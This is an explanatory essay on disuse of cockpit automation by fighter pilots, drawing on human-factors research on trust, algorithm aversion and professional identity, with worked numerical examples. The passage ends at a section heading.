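# Why fighter pilots under-use reliable automation: disuse, professional identity and accountability

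## What is disuse of automation, and when is ignoring a machine a mistake?

Disuse of automation means failing to use an automatic aid, or overriding it, when using it would have given a better result. The term comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Misuse is the opposite error of relying on automation when one's own judgement or another source would have given a better result. Fighter pilots have ignored, opposed or switched off aids that would have helped them. A common explanation is their profession, in which pilots rank one another by flying skill and answer personally for what the aircraft does. A simpler explanation is that many of the aids were faulty when pilots rejected them. A pilot who leaves a faulty aid switched off has made no mistake, so calling a refusal disuse requires testing whether the aid would have given a better result.

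A fighter pilot flies a fast, armed aircraft built mainly to find and destroy other aircraft, though most modern fighters also attack ground targets. Many fighters have a single seat, so one pilot flies, works the radar and weapons, talks to the rest of the formation and decides whom to shoot at, sometimes in turns so tight that the pilot's body feels several times heavier than normal.

Cockpit aids take over some of this work. Warnings alert the pilot to rising ground or an incoming missile, but the pilot has to act. Automatic controls move the aircraft. An autopilot holds height and heading, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control at the last moment to stop a fighter from flying into the ground. Recommendations suggest answers to questions such as whether a radar contact is friend or foe. The newest aids are uncrewed wingmen, semi-autonomous aircraft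 that fly with the crewed fighter. A pilot can refuse these aids by ignoring a warning, disengaging an autopilot, overruling a recommendation, or giving an uncrewed wingman only the simplest jobs.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use means that an operator chooses to turn automation on or off, whether or not the choice is wise. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. One form of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with only the tasks that were not automated.

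Parasuraman and Riley argue that automation abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. When abuse leads pilots to ignore a system, part of the blame belongs to the people who introduced it. If an air force installs a warning that sounds on every low pass and its pilots learn to ignore it, the problem began with the procurement office.

In their account, false alarms are the common cause of disuse, often for a statistical reason. Whoever sets an alarm's threshold trades false alarms against missed dangers, and designers tend to forget the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. Suppose a terrain warning sounds in 99 of every 100 real emergencies and on only 1 of every 100 safe occasions. If 1 occasion in 1,000 is an emergency, then 100,000 occasions produce 99 true warnings and 999 false ones. The chance of real danger when the warning sounds is therefore about 9%, so a crew that has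 learned to expect a false alarm is usually right.

Ignoring this warning would be disuse despite its poor record, because a 9% chance of hitting a hillside easily justifies a short climb. If the danger were less serious or the response more disruptive, ignoring the warning could be reasonable. Psychologists use the term "cry wolf" effect for the habit of disregarding an alarm that has often been wrong. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, cites work by Bliss and colleagues in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect.

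Besides alarms, Parasuraman and Riley list trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation. They warn that these influences interact, and that individuals differ so much that it is difficult to predict who will use an aid. People may even do a task themselves when they know the aid would do it better, which researchers call an intent error.

### Trust and reliance

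Trust is an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to what another person or a machine does, while reliance is the behaviour of letting automation act or acting on its output. Much of the research literature blurs the two, and Lee and See set out to separate them in their review *Trust in automation* (2004). They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs about the automation produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Trust, which they define as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, comes between beliefs and intention.

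A pilot may trust an autopilot but not use it, because he has no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. He may also use a device he distrusts because the rules require it. A switched-off aid is therefore weak evidence of low trust, and high trust reported on a questionnaire is weak evidence of use. Lee and See admit that treating reliance as all-or-nothing is a simplification, since complex automation has many modes and people may use only some of them.

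Lee and See's best-known diagram plots trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. Along the diagonal, trust matches what the automation can do, and calibration is the closeness of that match. Above the diagonal is over-trust, which may lead to misuse. Below it is under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust" and which may lead to disuse. A person's position relative to the diagonal depends on both trust and capability, so a pilot with very little trust in a poor aid is well calibrated, while a pilot with a fair amount of trust in an excellent one is below the line.

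Calibration can also fail in finer ways. Lee and See use "resolution" for how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. A pilot who trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. "Functional specificity" means trust follows the separate functions of a system, so someone may trust a radar to track a contact but doubt its identification of the contact. "Temporal specificity" means trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A pilot lacks temporal specificity if he doubts a sensor in clear air because it once failed in heavy rain.

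People base their trust in automation on what it does, how it works and why it was built, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. A new system has little record of performance, so its first users rely on reputation and gossip. A group's experience with automation also affects its trust. Lee and See report a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. That result counts against any claim that pilots in general are averse to automation, though students are an odd comparison group and Lee and See do not discuss fighter pilots separately. They add that very little research had examined how individual, organisational and cultural context affects trust in automation.

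### The test, and a worked example

Dzindolet and colleagues tie disuse to rational choice. A rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and failing to rely on it then is disuse. Misuse is relying on the aid when ignoring it would give a better result. Historical cases need a slightly stricter definition, in which non-use counts as disuse only if, judging by the evidence available at the time, the aid would have done better in those cases.

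The phrase "in the cases at issue" matters because an aid with an excellent overall record may be poor in the conditions in which a particular squadron flies. "At the time" rules out judging pilots by hindsight. One unlucky outcome does not turn a sensible override into disuse, and a device's success after ten years of repairs is little evidence that pilots were wrong to reject the first version. But the evidence available includes what pilots could have learned from trials. Otherwise, every ill-informed refusal would count as reasonable.

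Some diagnostic aids are too unreliable to be worth using. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of people who work with imperfect automation while doing a second task, puts the threshold at around 75% reliability. Below that, people would do better to ignore the aid, but they may keep depending on it, which is misuse.

The harder case is an aid that is better than the pilot and still makes mistakes. Take a friend-or-foe call in which the aid is right 90% of the time and the pilot 80%. Assume that their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. In 100 calls the average result is:

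| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot right | 72 | 8 |
| Pilot wrong | 18 | 2 |

The pilot and the aid disagree on 26 of the 100 calls, and the aid is right in 18 of those, or 69%. A pilot who always follows the aid gets 90 calls right, compared with 80 if he always follows his own judgment. The difference comes entirely from the 26 disagreements, because he and the aid give the same answer on the other 74 calls.

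Because the pilot is competent, his disagreement is evidence that the aid is wrong, and it lowers the probability that the aid is right from 90% to 69%. The aid is still more likely right than wrong, so a pilot who knows only that he disagrees should defer to it. If he tosses a coin at each disagreement, he will be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% if he always defers.

Overriding the aid improves the pilot's score only if he can tell which disagreements are the aid's errors. He scores 90 by always following the aid. Each correct override adds a point, and each mistaken one subtracts a point. If he could always tell which was which, he would score 98, because he and the aid both get the other 2 calls wrong.

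He does not need to understand the aid's software to have some of this discernment. It may be enough to know when he can see well. Suppose he has a clear view in half of the calls and is right 98% of the time, while in the other half there is haze and he is right 62% of the time. His average is still 80%, and the aid is right 90% of the time in both conditions. In the clear half, he and the aid disagree about 6 times per 100 calls overall, and he is right in about 5 of those. If he overrides the aid in clear air and follows it in haze, he is right 94% of the time, compared with 90% if he always follows it. If he overrides it in haze as well, he is back to 80%. Only the second habit is disuse, though an outsider who merely counted overrides might call both resistance to automation.

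The example rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the pilot and the aid err independently. If they work from the same radar picture, they will often go wrong together. In the extreme case, where the pilot errs every time the aid does, they disagree in only 10 calls and the aid is right in all of them, so overriding it is always a mistake. The second assumption is that all errors are equally bad, but killing a friend is plainly worse than letting an enemy go. Suppose the aid's output is "foe" and the pilot believes "friend", that friends and foes are equally common, and that both the pilot and the aid judge friends as accurately as foes. The odds that the contact is a foe are 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1. If killing a friend is more than 2.25 times as bad as sparing a foe, the pilot should hold fire. Doing so would not be disuse, even though the aid is probably right.

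### Disuse in the laboratory and in accident records

Experimenters can measure disuse because they know the correct answer, the aid's answer and the person's answer on every trial. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a study in which people viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for about three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. After each slide, an aid that was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate, depending on the group, displayed "present" or "absent" before the participants gave their own answers. Participants erred on 27% of the trials where the aid was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and on 13% of the trials where it was right, which they counted as disuse. They concluded that people who saw the aid's answer before deciding were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it.

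Those rates do not show which kind of error was more common, because a good aid is seldom wrong. In 100 trials with a 90% reliable aid, a 13% error rate on the 90 correct outputs gives about 12 wrong answers, while a 27% error rate on the 10 incorrect outputs gives about 3. With a 60% reliable aid, the figures are about 8 and 11. These are rough estimates, because the report gives one pair of rates for all three groups, but it is clear enough that disuse accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors as the aid improves.

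In a second set of studies, participants committed to an answer in each trial before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's in ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among those whom the experimenters had told that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. These participants had the evidence and a reason to act on it, so their choice meets the test for disuse. However, they were students who could earn five dollars at most, and their situation was very different from a pilot's in a cockpit.

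Outside the laboratory, nobody records both the pilot's answer and the machine's. If automation contributes to a crash, its actions are part of the sequence of events. Olson, in a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, notes that the drawbacks of cockpit automation often appear as accidents and incidents that investigators attribute to breakdowns between the pilot and the automated system. If a pilot switches an aid off, there is usually no log of what it would have done, and a single-seat fighter has no second crew member to report it. The result may be a missed target or a slightly worse mission, which no accident board examines. If the aircraft crashes, the report may simply blame the pilot.

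Lee and See's opening examples fit this pattern. They illustrate misuse with an airliner crash and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and the mills lost some of the benefit.

Ignored warnings are a partial exception, because the consequences can be disastrous and silencing a warning may leave physical evidence, although simply disregarding it leaves no such trace. In January 1987 a Conrail locomotive passed trackside signals and moved into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. The Los Angeles Times article *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987) reported that investigators found tape over a whistle in the cab that could have warned the engineer to slow down. Some engineers said that crews muffled the whistle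 because it was annoying, but this train's engineer denied having taped it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the engineer's impairment from marijuana and the lack of automatic backup devices, and it listed the muted whistle as a contributing factor.

The benefits of heeding a warning can just as easily go unrecorded, because a crew that climbs in time has an uneventful flight. *TAWS/EGPWS Misunderstandings* (2006), a reader's letter published by the Flight Safety Foundation, makes this complaint about terrain warnings in airliners. Honeywell, the manufacturer, reported over 30 aircraft saved, but the letter put the true number at probably over 100. It also said that many firms that analyse flight data were dismissing warnings as faults without justification.

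## Why would a skilled person refuse an aid that does the job better?

People decide whether to use an aid by comparing it with themselves, so they can think highly of a machine and still leave it off. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray based a model of the choice on this comparison. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

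In the model, operators choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse is true. The pilot in the friend-or-foe example is right 80% of the time, and his aid is right 90% of the time. If he knows the aid's accuracy but believes that he is right 95% of the time, he will overrule the aid even though his trust in it is perfectly calibrated. Briefing him on the aid's accuracy would not change this, because his mistake is about his own accuracy.

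The participants also tended to stick to their habits. Some leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and Dzindolet and colleagues point out that people rarely changed an allocation within a session, even after a breakdown. If switching takes effort, people tend to stay in the mode they started in. A pilot who learned a task by hand may keep doing it by hand without ever having evaluated the aid.

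### How people misjudge the comparison

Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce, psychologists who studied automation for the US Army, developed the comparison into a broader framework. They call its outcome the perceived utility of the aid, meaning how reliable a person thinks the aid is relative to how reliable he thinks he is. The framework implies that making an aid more reliable will not increase its use until people believe it is better than they are. If a pilot puts his own accuracy at 80%, improving the aid from 60% to 75% should not change his behaviour. Dzindolet and colleagues use this to explain why people relied more on reliable automation in some experiments but not in others. The explanation is hard to refute, though, because it fits either result unless experimenters also record what participants think of their own ability.

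Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, sorted the causes of bad choices about using automation by what the operator knows. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise he can choose between the aid and manual control. In an appraisal error, he misjudges how well he or the aid would do. In an action error, which later work calls an intent error, he knowingly picks the worse option.

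Operators can misjudge either their own performance or the aid's. People tend to overrate themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues infer that operators will overrate their manual skill, citing research in which people exaggerated their share of group work and overestimated how many tasks they could finish in a given time. The inference is plausible, but the cited research concerns quite different activities.

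People may also overrate the aid, at least before they have used it. Before one of the experiments on spotting camouflaged soldiers, half of the participants expected help from an automatic contrast detector and half from a previous participant. The instructions warned that neither was perfect. On average, they predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and the person 46, so these students did not start with a prejudice against machines. A pilot's first expectations could be very different, since he may already have heard what his squadron thinks of the device.

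People who expect a lot from an aid can be easily disappointed by it. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve the trust, so explaining an aid's errors can replace disuse with misuse.

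A good explanation should help people judge when to doubt the aid. If an operator learns that a contrast detector misclassifies man-shaped shadows as soldiers, he can check the shadows and accept its answers elsewhere. An explanation that only makes errors seem excusable doesn't help him decide which answers to check.

In another of the group's experiments, telling participants about the detector's superior performance, either after each slide or after all 200, also reduced disuse but did not eliminate it. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a study by Moes and others in which 67% of college students chose to ignore their aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

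*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, gave the usual name to people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In five forecasting studies, participants watched a statistical model make predictions, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future predictions or the person's. Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in the person after the same mistake.

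The forecasters seem to have made an appraisal error because they applied a double standard. They had relevant evidence, but they took a machine's error as a worse sign of future performance than an identical human error. It is less clear why Lee and Moray's participants mostly kept their settings after breakdowns. One difference is that the pasteurisation plant also broke down under manual control, so switching to manual did not avoid the problem. Its operators could also change their minds at any time, while the forecasters made a single choice after watching a performance. A pilot's situation may resemble either case. He can disengage an autopilot and re-engage it in seconds, but a squadron that decides after one bad trial to leave a system off may not revisit the decision for years.

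### Knowing that the aid is better

Misjudgement does not easily explain why the 81% in the soldier-detection experiments kept to their own answers, because they were choosing about trials that were already over and had seen the totals. Either they did not believe the totals or they preferred their own answers for some other reason.

In one experiment, participants justified their choices in writing. About 23% said that they did not trust the aid as much as they trusted themselves. Others wrote that it would be unfair to be rewarded for anything but their own work. This sense of obligation was much more common when the aid was another person (44%) than when it was a machine (17%). If it came from rivalry with machines, one would expect the reverse.

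Among students who had learned that they and the aid were about equally accurate, 71% said that switching to the aid would not have earned them more. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that these students kept their own answers to maintain an illusion of control. But choosing either of two options that pay the same is rational, so their choice was not disuse. Written justifications are also weak evidence of motive, since people can invent a respectable reason after the fact.

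The stakes were also small. If a student was wrong on 20% of slides and the aid on 10%, choosing his own answers would cost him 50 cents on average. He might accept that loss to feel that he had earned his lunch, so calling his choice an error assumes that he cared only about the coupons.

In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) tested whether people resist using a machine because they see it as a competitor. They called this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, won and died of the effort. They told operators how many errors they and an automated device had made on a target-detection task. Some operators then chose between relying on their own performance and relying on the device. Others chose between another person's performance and the device, so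 they had less personal stake in the unaided score.

Operators who could choose to rely on themselves showed more disuse (refusing a better aid) and less misuse (relying on a worse one). Their errors shifted towards self-reliance, as though each operator had added a few points to his own score. Confusion about the numbers should have increased both kinds of error. If the bonus were five percentage points, for example, an operator would wrongly refuse an aid three points better than he is, but would also correctly refuse one three points worse.

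This is the closest laboratory counterpart to professional pride, and it suggests that favouring one's own skill does harm only when the aid is better. Pilots given a series of poor aids may benefit from this preference for years, then continue to refuse when a good one arrives.

Operators who prefer their own performance to a machine's might equally prefer it to another person's, but Beck and colleagues gave neither of their groups that choice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another human. Participants heavily under-used both advisers, so some of what looks like resistance to automation may be a general reluctance to take advice. Participants also have little professional identity at stake in an experimental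 session. A fighter pilot has spent years acquiring the skill that an aid replaces, so the effect Beck and colleagues found could be larger in a cockpit, but they did not test that.

Dzindolet and colleagues expected high stakes to make disuse worse. In their framework, people put more effort into a task when success is valuable or failure is costly, and people who are trying hard are less inclined to hand the task over. They wrote that disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat, where misuse "may not exist at all". They cited interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems.

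The evidence for this is poor. The same report predicts elsewhere that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in its experiments, but those experiments did not vary the stakes. Later events also count against the claim about misuse in combat. In 2003, two accidents involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Faulty automated tracking and identification contributed to both, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

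### Do experts refuse more often?

Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) found that people do not always dislike algorithms. In their experiments, participants typically made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards the advice. Lay people moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which fits the John Henry result.

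The preference for algorithmic advice also weakened with expertise. National security professionals who made forecasts as part of their jobs relied on it less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This disuse by experienced professionals is closer to the fighter pilot's case than anything from the student experiments. But forecasters have time to think, and they often wait months to learn whether they were right. Pilots usually find out much sooner, which gives them a better chance of learning how good they really are.

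Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a military task on a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The experimenters randomly described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

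They also scored each participant's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, novices are averse to AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable rely on it about as much as they should.

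Switching rates cannot establish all of that. The most knowledgeable participants switched less than the novices, so by this measure they were the most averse group. Whether they were right to switch less depends on the quality of the advice, which the experimenters had made correct or incorrect at random. The advice was wrong about half the time, so a participant who could do as well as a coin toss would, on average, have lost nothing by ignoring it entirely.

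Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that knowledge of AI helps people judge when to rely on an aid. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using the aid rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. However, the result for the highest levels of AI background is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

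Skill at the task also reduced switching after AI advice. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Lee and Moray's model predicts this, and it is sensible because people who are good at a task have less to gain from advice. The best performers also took the AI's quality into account, switching about 20% of the time when it had been extensively tested and 16% when it had not. Most participants had little skill, however, and the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing.

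Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The two groups failed to follow correct advice, which the researchers called algorithm aversion, at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). The researchers concluded that whatever protects cadets from accepting bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

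The aversion figures are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But if 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials with advice, and the published percentages are based on 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer after the AI agreed would be counted as averse to algorithms.

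The comparison changes after a rough correction for how often each group started with a wrong answer. If half of the 516 trials had correct advice, the cadets switched to the right answer in about 29 of them. They had been right 77% of the time in the practice rounds. At that rate, they would have started with about 59 wrong answers that the AI could correct, and they accepted roughly half of the corrections. The civilians had been right 52% of the time in practice, and the same calculation gives about 78 accepted corrections out of 382, or a fifth. These numbers are only indicative because the real rounds were harder than the practice ones, but they suggest that the cadets may have been better at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

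The cadets also changed their answers more often when the aid was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. These results don't look like hostility to machines. However, training may not be the reason the cadets and civilians differed, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit.

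### Telling the explanations apart

If a pilot overrules an aid because he overrates himself, which is an appraisal error, an accurate record of his own results and the aid's should change his mind. The same record should not correct an intent error, because a pilot who makes one already knows the aid does better.

The soldier-detection experiments come close to this test. Feedback reduced disuse, so misjudgement must have caused some of it. Large majorities of some groups still refused the better aid after feedback, which may be intent error, but people may not believe the information they are given. A student may think he was unlucky or was improving towards the end. A pilot may object, perhaps with good reason, that the trials took place in clear weather over a desert, while he flies over mountains in cloud.

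A better experiment would ask participants to estimate their own accuracy and the aid's, both before and after they see the record. Participants who revise their estimates and start using the aid had made an appraisal error. Those who accept that the aid is better but still refuse it have a different reason, which the experimenter could investigate by offering them a human adviser with the same record. Participants who refuse the adviser too may dislike taking advice, while those who accept object to the machine.

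Even then, partial use of an aid would be hard to interpret. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect a signal, with and without a diagnostic aid, while the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. According to its subtitle, operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Inertia could produce a similar pattern, even if people don't resent a machine more as it gets better. The pilot in the friend-or-foe example loses 5 points if he settles every disagreement with his 90% reliable aid by tossing a coin instead of deferring. With a 98% reliable aid, he would lose 9 points by doing the same.

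Whether the person or the aid answers first also matters. In the soldier-detection experiments, misuse was more common when the aid answered first, and disuse was more common when the participant did. Participants also made different decisions in the two set-ups, either a judgement on every slide or a single choice of whom to rely on, so order may not be the whole explanation. But Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, and Logg and colleagues all had participants answer before they received advice, which may encourage people to defend their first answer. A pilot who has identified a contact by eye before the aid displays its answer is in a similar position. If he sees the aid's label on the radar screen before he has formed a view, he may be more at risk of automation bias.

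Most of the participants in these experiments were students, members of the public, army cadets or professional forecasters rather than pilots, and most of them were working on unfamiliar tasks for small rewards. The experiments show that people can refuse a better aid for reasons other than doubt about its reliability, but they do not show how often fighter pilots do so. A pilot may also have aims that a count of correct answers leaves out, such as keeping his manual skills sharp in case the aid fails. If he flies an approach by hand for practice, knowing the autopilot would fly it more smoothly, he has made an intent error only if a smooth approach was all he wanted.

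## What in the fighter pilot's professional identity works against automation?

Students who refused the better aid in the soldier-detection experiments gave up about 50 cents each, and nobody whose opinion they valued was watching. Fighter pilots work among colleagues who watch one another closely and compare results. If pilots turn down good automation for some reason other than doubt, concern for their standing with those colleagues is an obvious possible reason. "Culture" is too vague to test, so a testable claim has to specify which skills give a pilot standing, which aids replace those skills, and how pilots then behave.

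### What gives a pilot standing

The US Air Force starts sorting pilots by aircraft in flight school. In *Synchronizing Change and Air Force Culture*, Byrnes (2020), a serving major at the time, recalls a captain describing the ranking to a squadron commander, who nodded. The captain put fighters first, then bombers, then the various large aircraft, "and whatever after that". Byrnes calls this a "belief in a linear hierarchy of merit", in which a pilot's aircraft is supposed to show how good he is. He thinks the belief is false, and cites Air Force medical research that found no appreciable cognitive differences between drone pilots and pilots of traditional aircraft. The belief can still influence people who hold it.

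The US Navy's rules once included a similar ranking. According to a 2022 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, naval flight officers could not command squadrons in the 1960s because they flew as crew and did not control the aircraft. The Navy has since dropped the restriction, but it still evaluates pilots on how well they land, control and manoeuvre an aircraft. This high opinion of pilots extends beyond the US. *Tiger Check* (2019), a book review from the Indian defence institute IDSA, quotes the adage "All men are born equal, then a few become fighter pilots".

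Steven Fino, a US Air Force officer, spent about ten years flying and teaching in the F-15 fighter. His 2014 doctoral thesis, *Flying knights or Flying scientists*, was the basis for his book *Tiger Check*. It follows American pilots through the F-86 in Korea, the F-4 in Vietnam and the F-15 in test exercises in 1977. Fino argues that these pilots were invested in a "fighter pilot myth" dating from the First World War. *#Reviewing Tiger Check*, by Laslie and Wetzel, lists the myth's three tenets: air combat is an honourable contest between individual warriors, the pilot's own skill decides who wins, and the number of aircraft he has shot down measures how good he is. In Korea the highest praise for a pilot was to call him a "tiger", meaning he was aggressive and had the nerve to fight at bad odds.

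The new equipment threatened the second tenet most. Engineers designed automatic fire control, which helps to aim and launch weapons, partly so that pilots could concentrate on flying. According to Fino, pilots then discovered that winning and surviving were coming to depend less on flying skill and more on skill with the fire control. He took his theme from a question in a 1952 issue of *Life* magazine about whether the pilots of future aircraft would be "aces" or "flying scientists".

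The F-4 also had a second crew member, who worked the radar from the back seat. Hankins (2018), a historian reviewing Fino's book, says this upset the pilots' social conventions, especially those about who got credit for a kill. Fino found that many men in both seats would rather have flown a single-seat fighter, even an older and more vulnerable one. They seem to have wanted to protect sole credit for a victory, which another officer could threaten as well as a machine.

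### Pilots who feared becoming passengers

The historian David Mindell, who supervised Fino's thesis, found a similar conflict among the test pilots of the early space age. In a NASA essay collection on the history of spaceflight (2023), he describes skill as personal, because it takes time to learn and seems to reside in the hands, and also social, because it earns respect and separates those who have it from those who don't. People who share a valued skill establish standards and police who may join them, and a technology that changes the skill can set off a fight over status.

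Mindell's book *Digital Apollo* describes two roles for the person in the cockpit. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* summarises them as "chauffeurs", who are detached from the machine they guide, and "airmen", who are involved in controlling it. Pilots' identity depended on a balance between stability and controllability. A very stable aircraft tends to correct itself when disturbed, so it needs less from the pilot. A less stable one can be more agile, but the pilot has to fly it attentively.

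Pilots who joined Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft program, risked becoming chauffeurs. The National Space Society's *Book Review* of *Digital Apollo* recounts that other pilots joked to early astronaut candidates about "spam in a can", and that the candidates themselves doubted how much flying they would do. The jokes bear on the identity explanation because they show that taking an automated job could expose a pilot to ridicule from colleagues. Ganssle, an engineer writing about the same history, says that some people at the first meeting of the Society of Experimental Test Pilots in 1957 feared that automation would put them out of work. Fear of unemployment can produce the same resistance as injured pride, and a historian may find it hard to separate the two.

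The test pilots also argued for control on grounds of reliability, whatever other motives they may have had. Those who had worked on the X-15 rocket plane attributed its high success rate to its pilots, and used this to argue that astronauts should be pilots rather than passengers. But pilots who wanted control did not always refuse automation. According to another review of Mindell's book, in HuffPost, Neil Armstrong was deeply disappointed that astronauts could not fly the Saturn V rocket off the pad, although simulations had shown that human reflexes were too slow. He still flew to the Moon on it. A pilot can dislike what an aid does to his role and still use it, so evidence that automation threatens pilots' identity does not by itself show that they under-use it.

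Soviet cosmonauts are a useful comparison because they came from different professions. In the same collection, the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how the first cosmonauts, who were pilots, tried to take control functions back from the machine. Later cosmonauts who saw themselves as researchers preferred to leave equipment upkeep to automatic systems, which gave them more time for experiments. Each group seems to have wanted to keep the work that defined it and automate the rest. But the two groups were talking about different tasks on different spacecraft, so differences in reliability may explain part of the contrast.

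### How an aid becomes a threat

Identity threat is the sense that a technology devalues the skills a profession uses to define and rank its members. Suppose that in a squadron's gunnery practice, one pilot hits a towed target on 60% of his passes and another on 30%, and everybody knows it. A new gunsight then raises both to 70%.

The gunsight has raised the weaker pilot's accuracy by 40 points and the better pilot's by 10, closing the 30-point gap that let the squadron see who was the better shot. If the better pilot cares enough about that lead, he may prefer a squadron without the gunsight, even though he would hit more targets with it.

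If the gunsight is optional, colleagues also draw conclusions about a pilot from whether he uses it. Weaker pilots have the most to gain and are likely to switch it on first. Using it then becomes a sign that a pilot can't shoot without it, so a good shot may leave it off to avoid being mistaken for a bad one. Making the gunsight compulsory would remove this stigma, because colleagues could no longer infer anything about a pilot from its use, but it would not restore better pilots' advantage over weaker ones.

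This sequence can break down if the squadron finds another skill to rank pilots by. Perhaps the gunsight needs careful setup, and some pilots are much better at it than others. The old skill then loses value, but the best pilots have a new way to stand out.

Researchers have measured identity threat more directly in medicine, where AI has started to compete with doctors at tasks that used to need expert reasoning. Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl surveyed medical students and professionals for *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished threats to professional recognition, roughly the respect doctors receive for their expertise, from threats to professional capabilities, or what doctors can do with that expertise. They found that both contributed to resistance to AI. The effect remained after they controlled for how far respondents thought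 AI would enhance their professional identity, so it wasn't simply due to threatened respondents seeing no professional benefit in AI.

In a squadron, a pilot facing a threat to recognition would worry that others will think less of him for using the gunsight. One facing a threat to capability would expect, perhaps correctly, that his own shooting will deteriorate because the gunsight does it for him.

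But the survey measured attitudes, not use. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already dislike AI may be more willing to agree that it threatens their profession. A survey of pilots would need to control for appraisal errors, then test whether identity threat still predicts which pilots leave the aid off.

### Does courage require danger?

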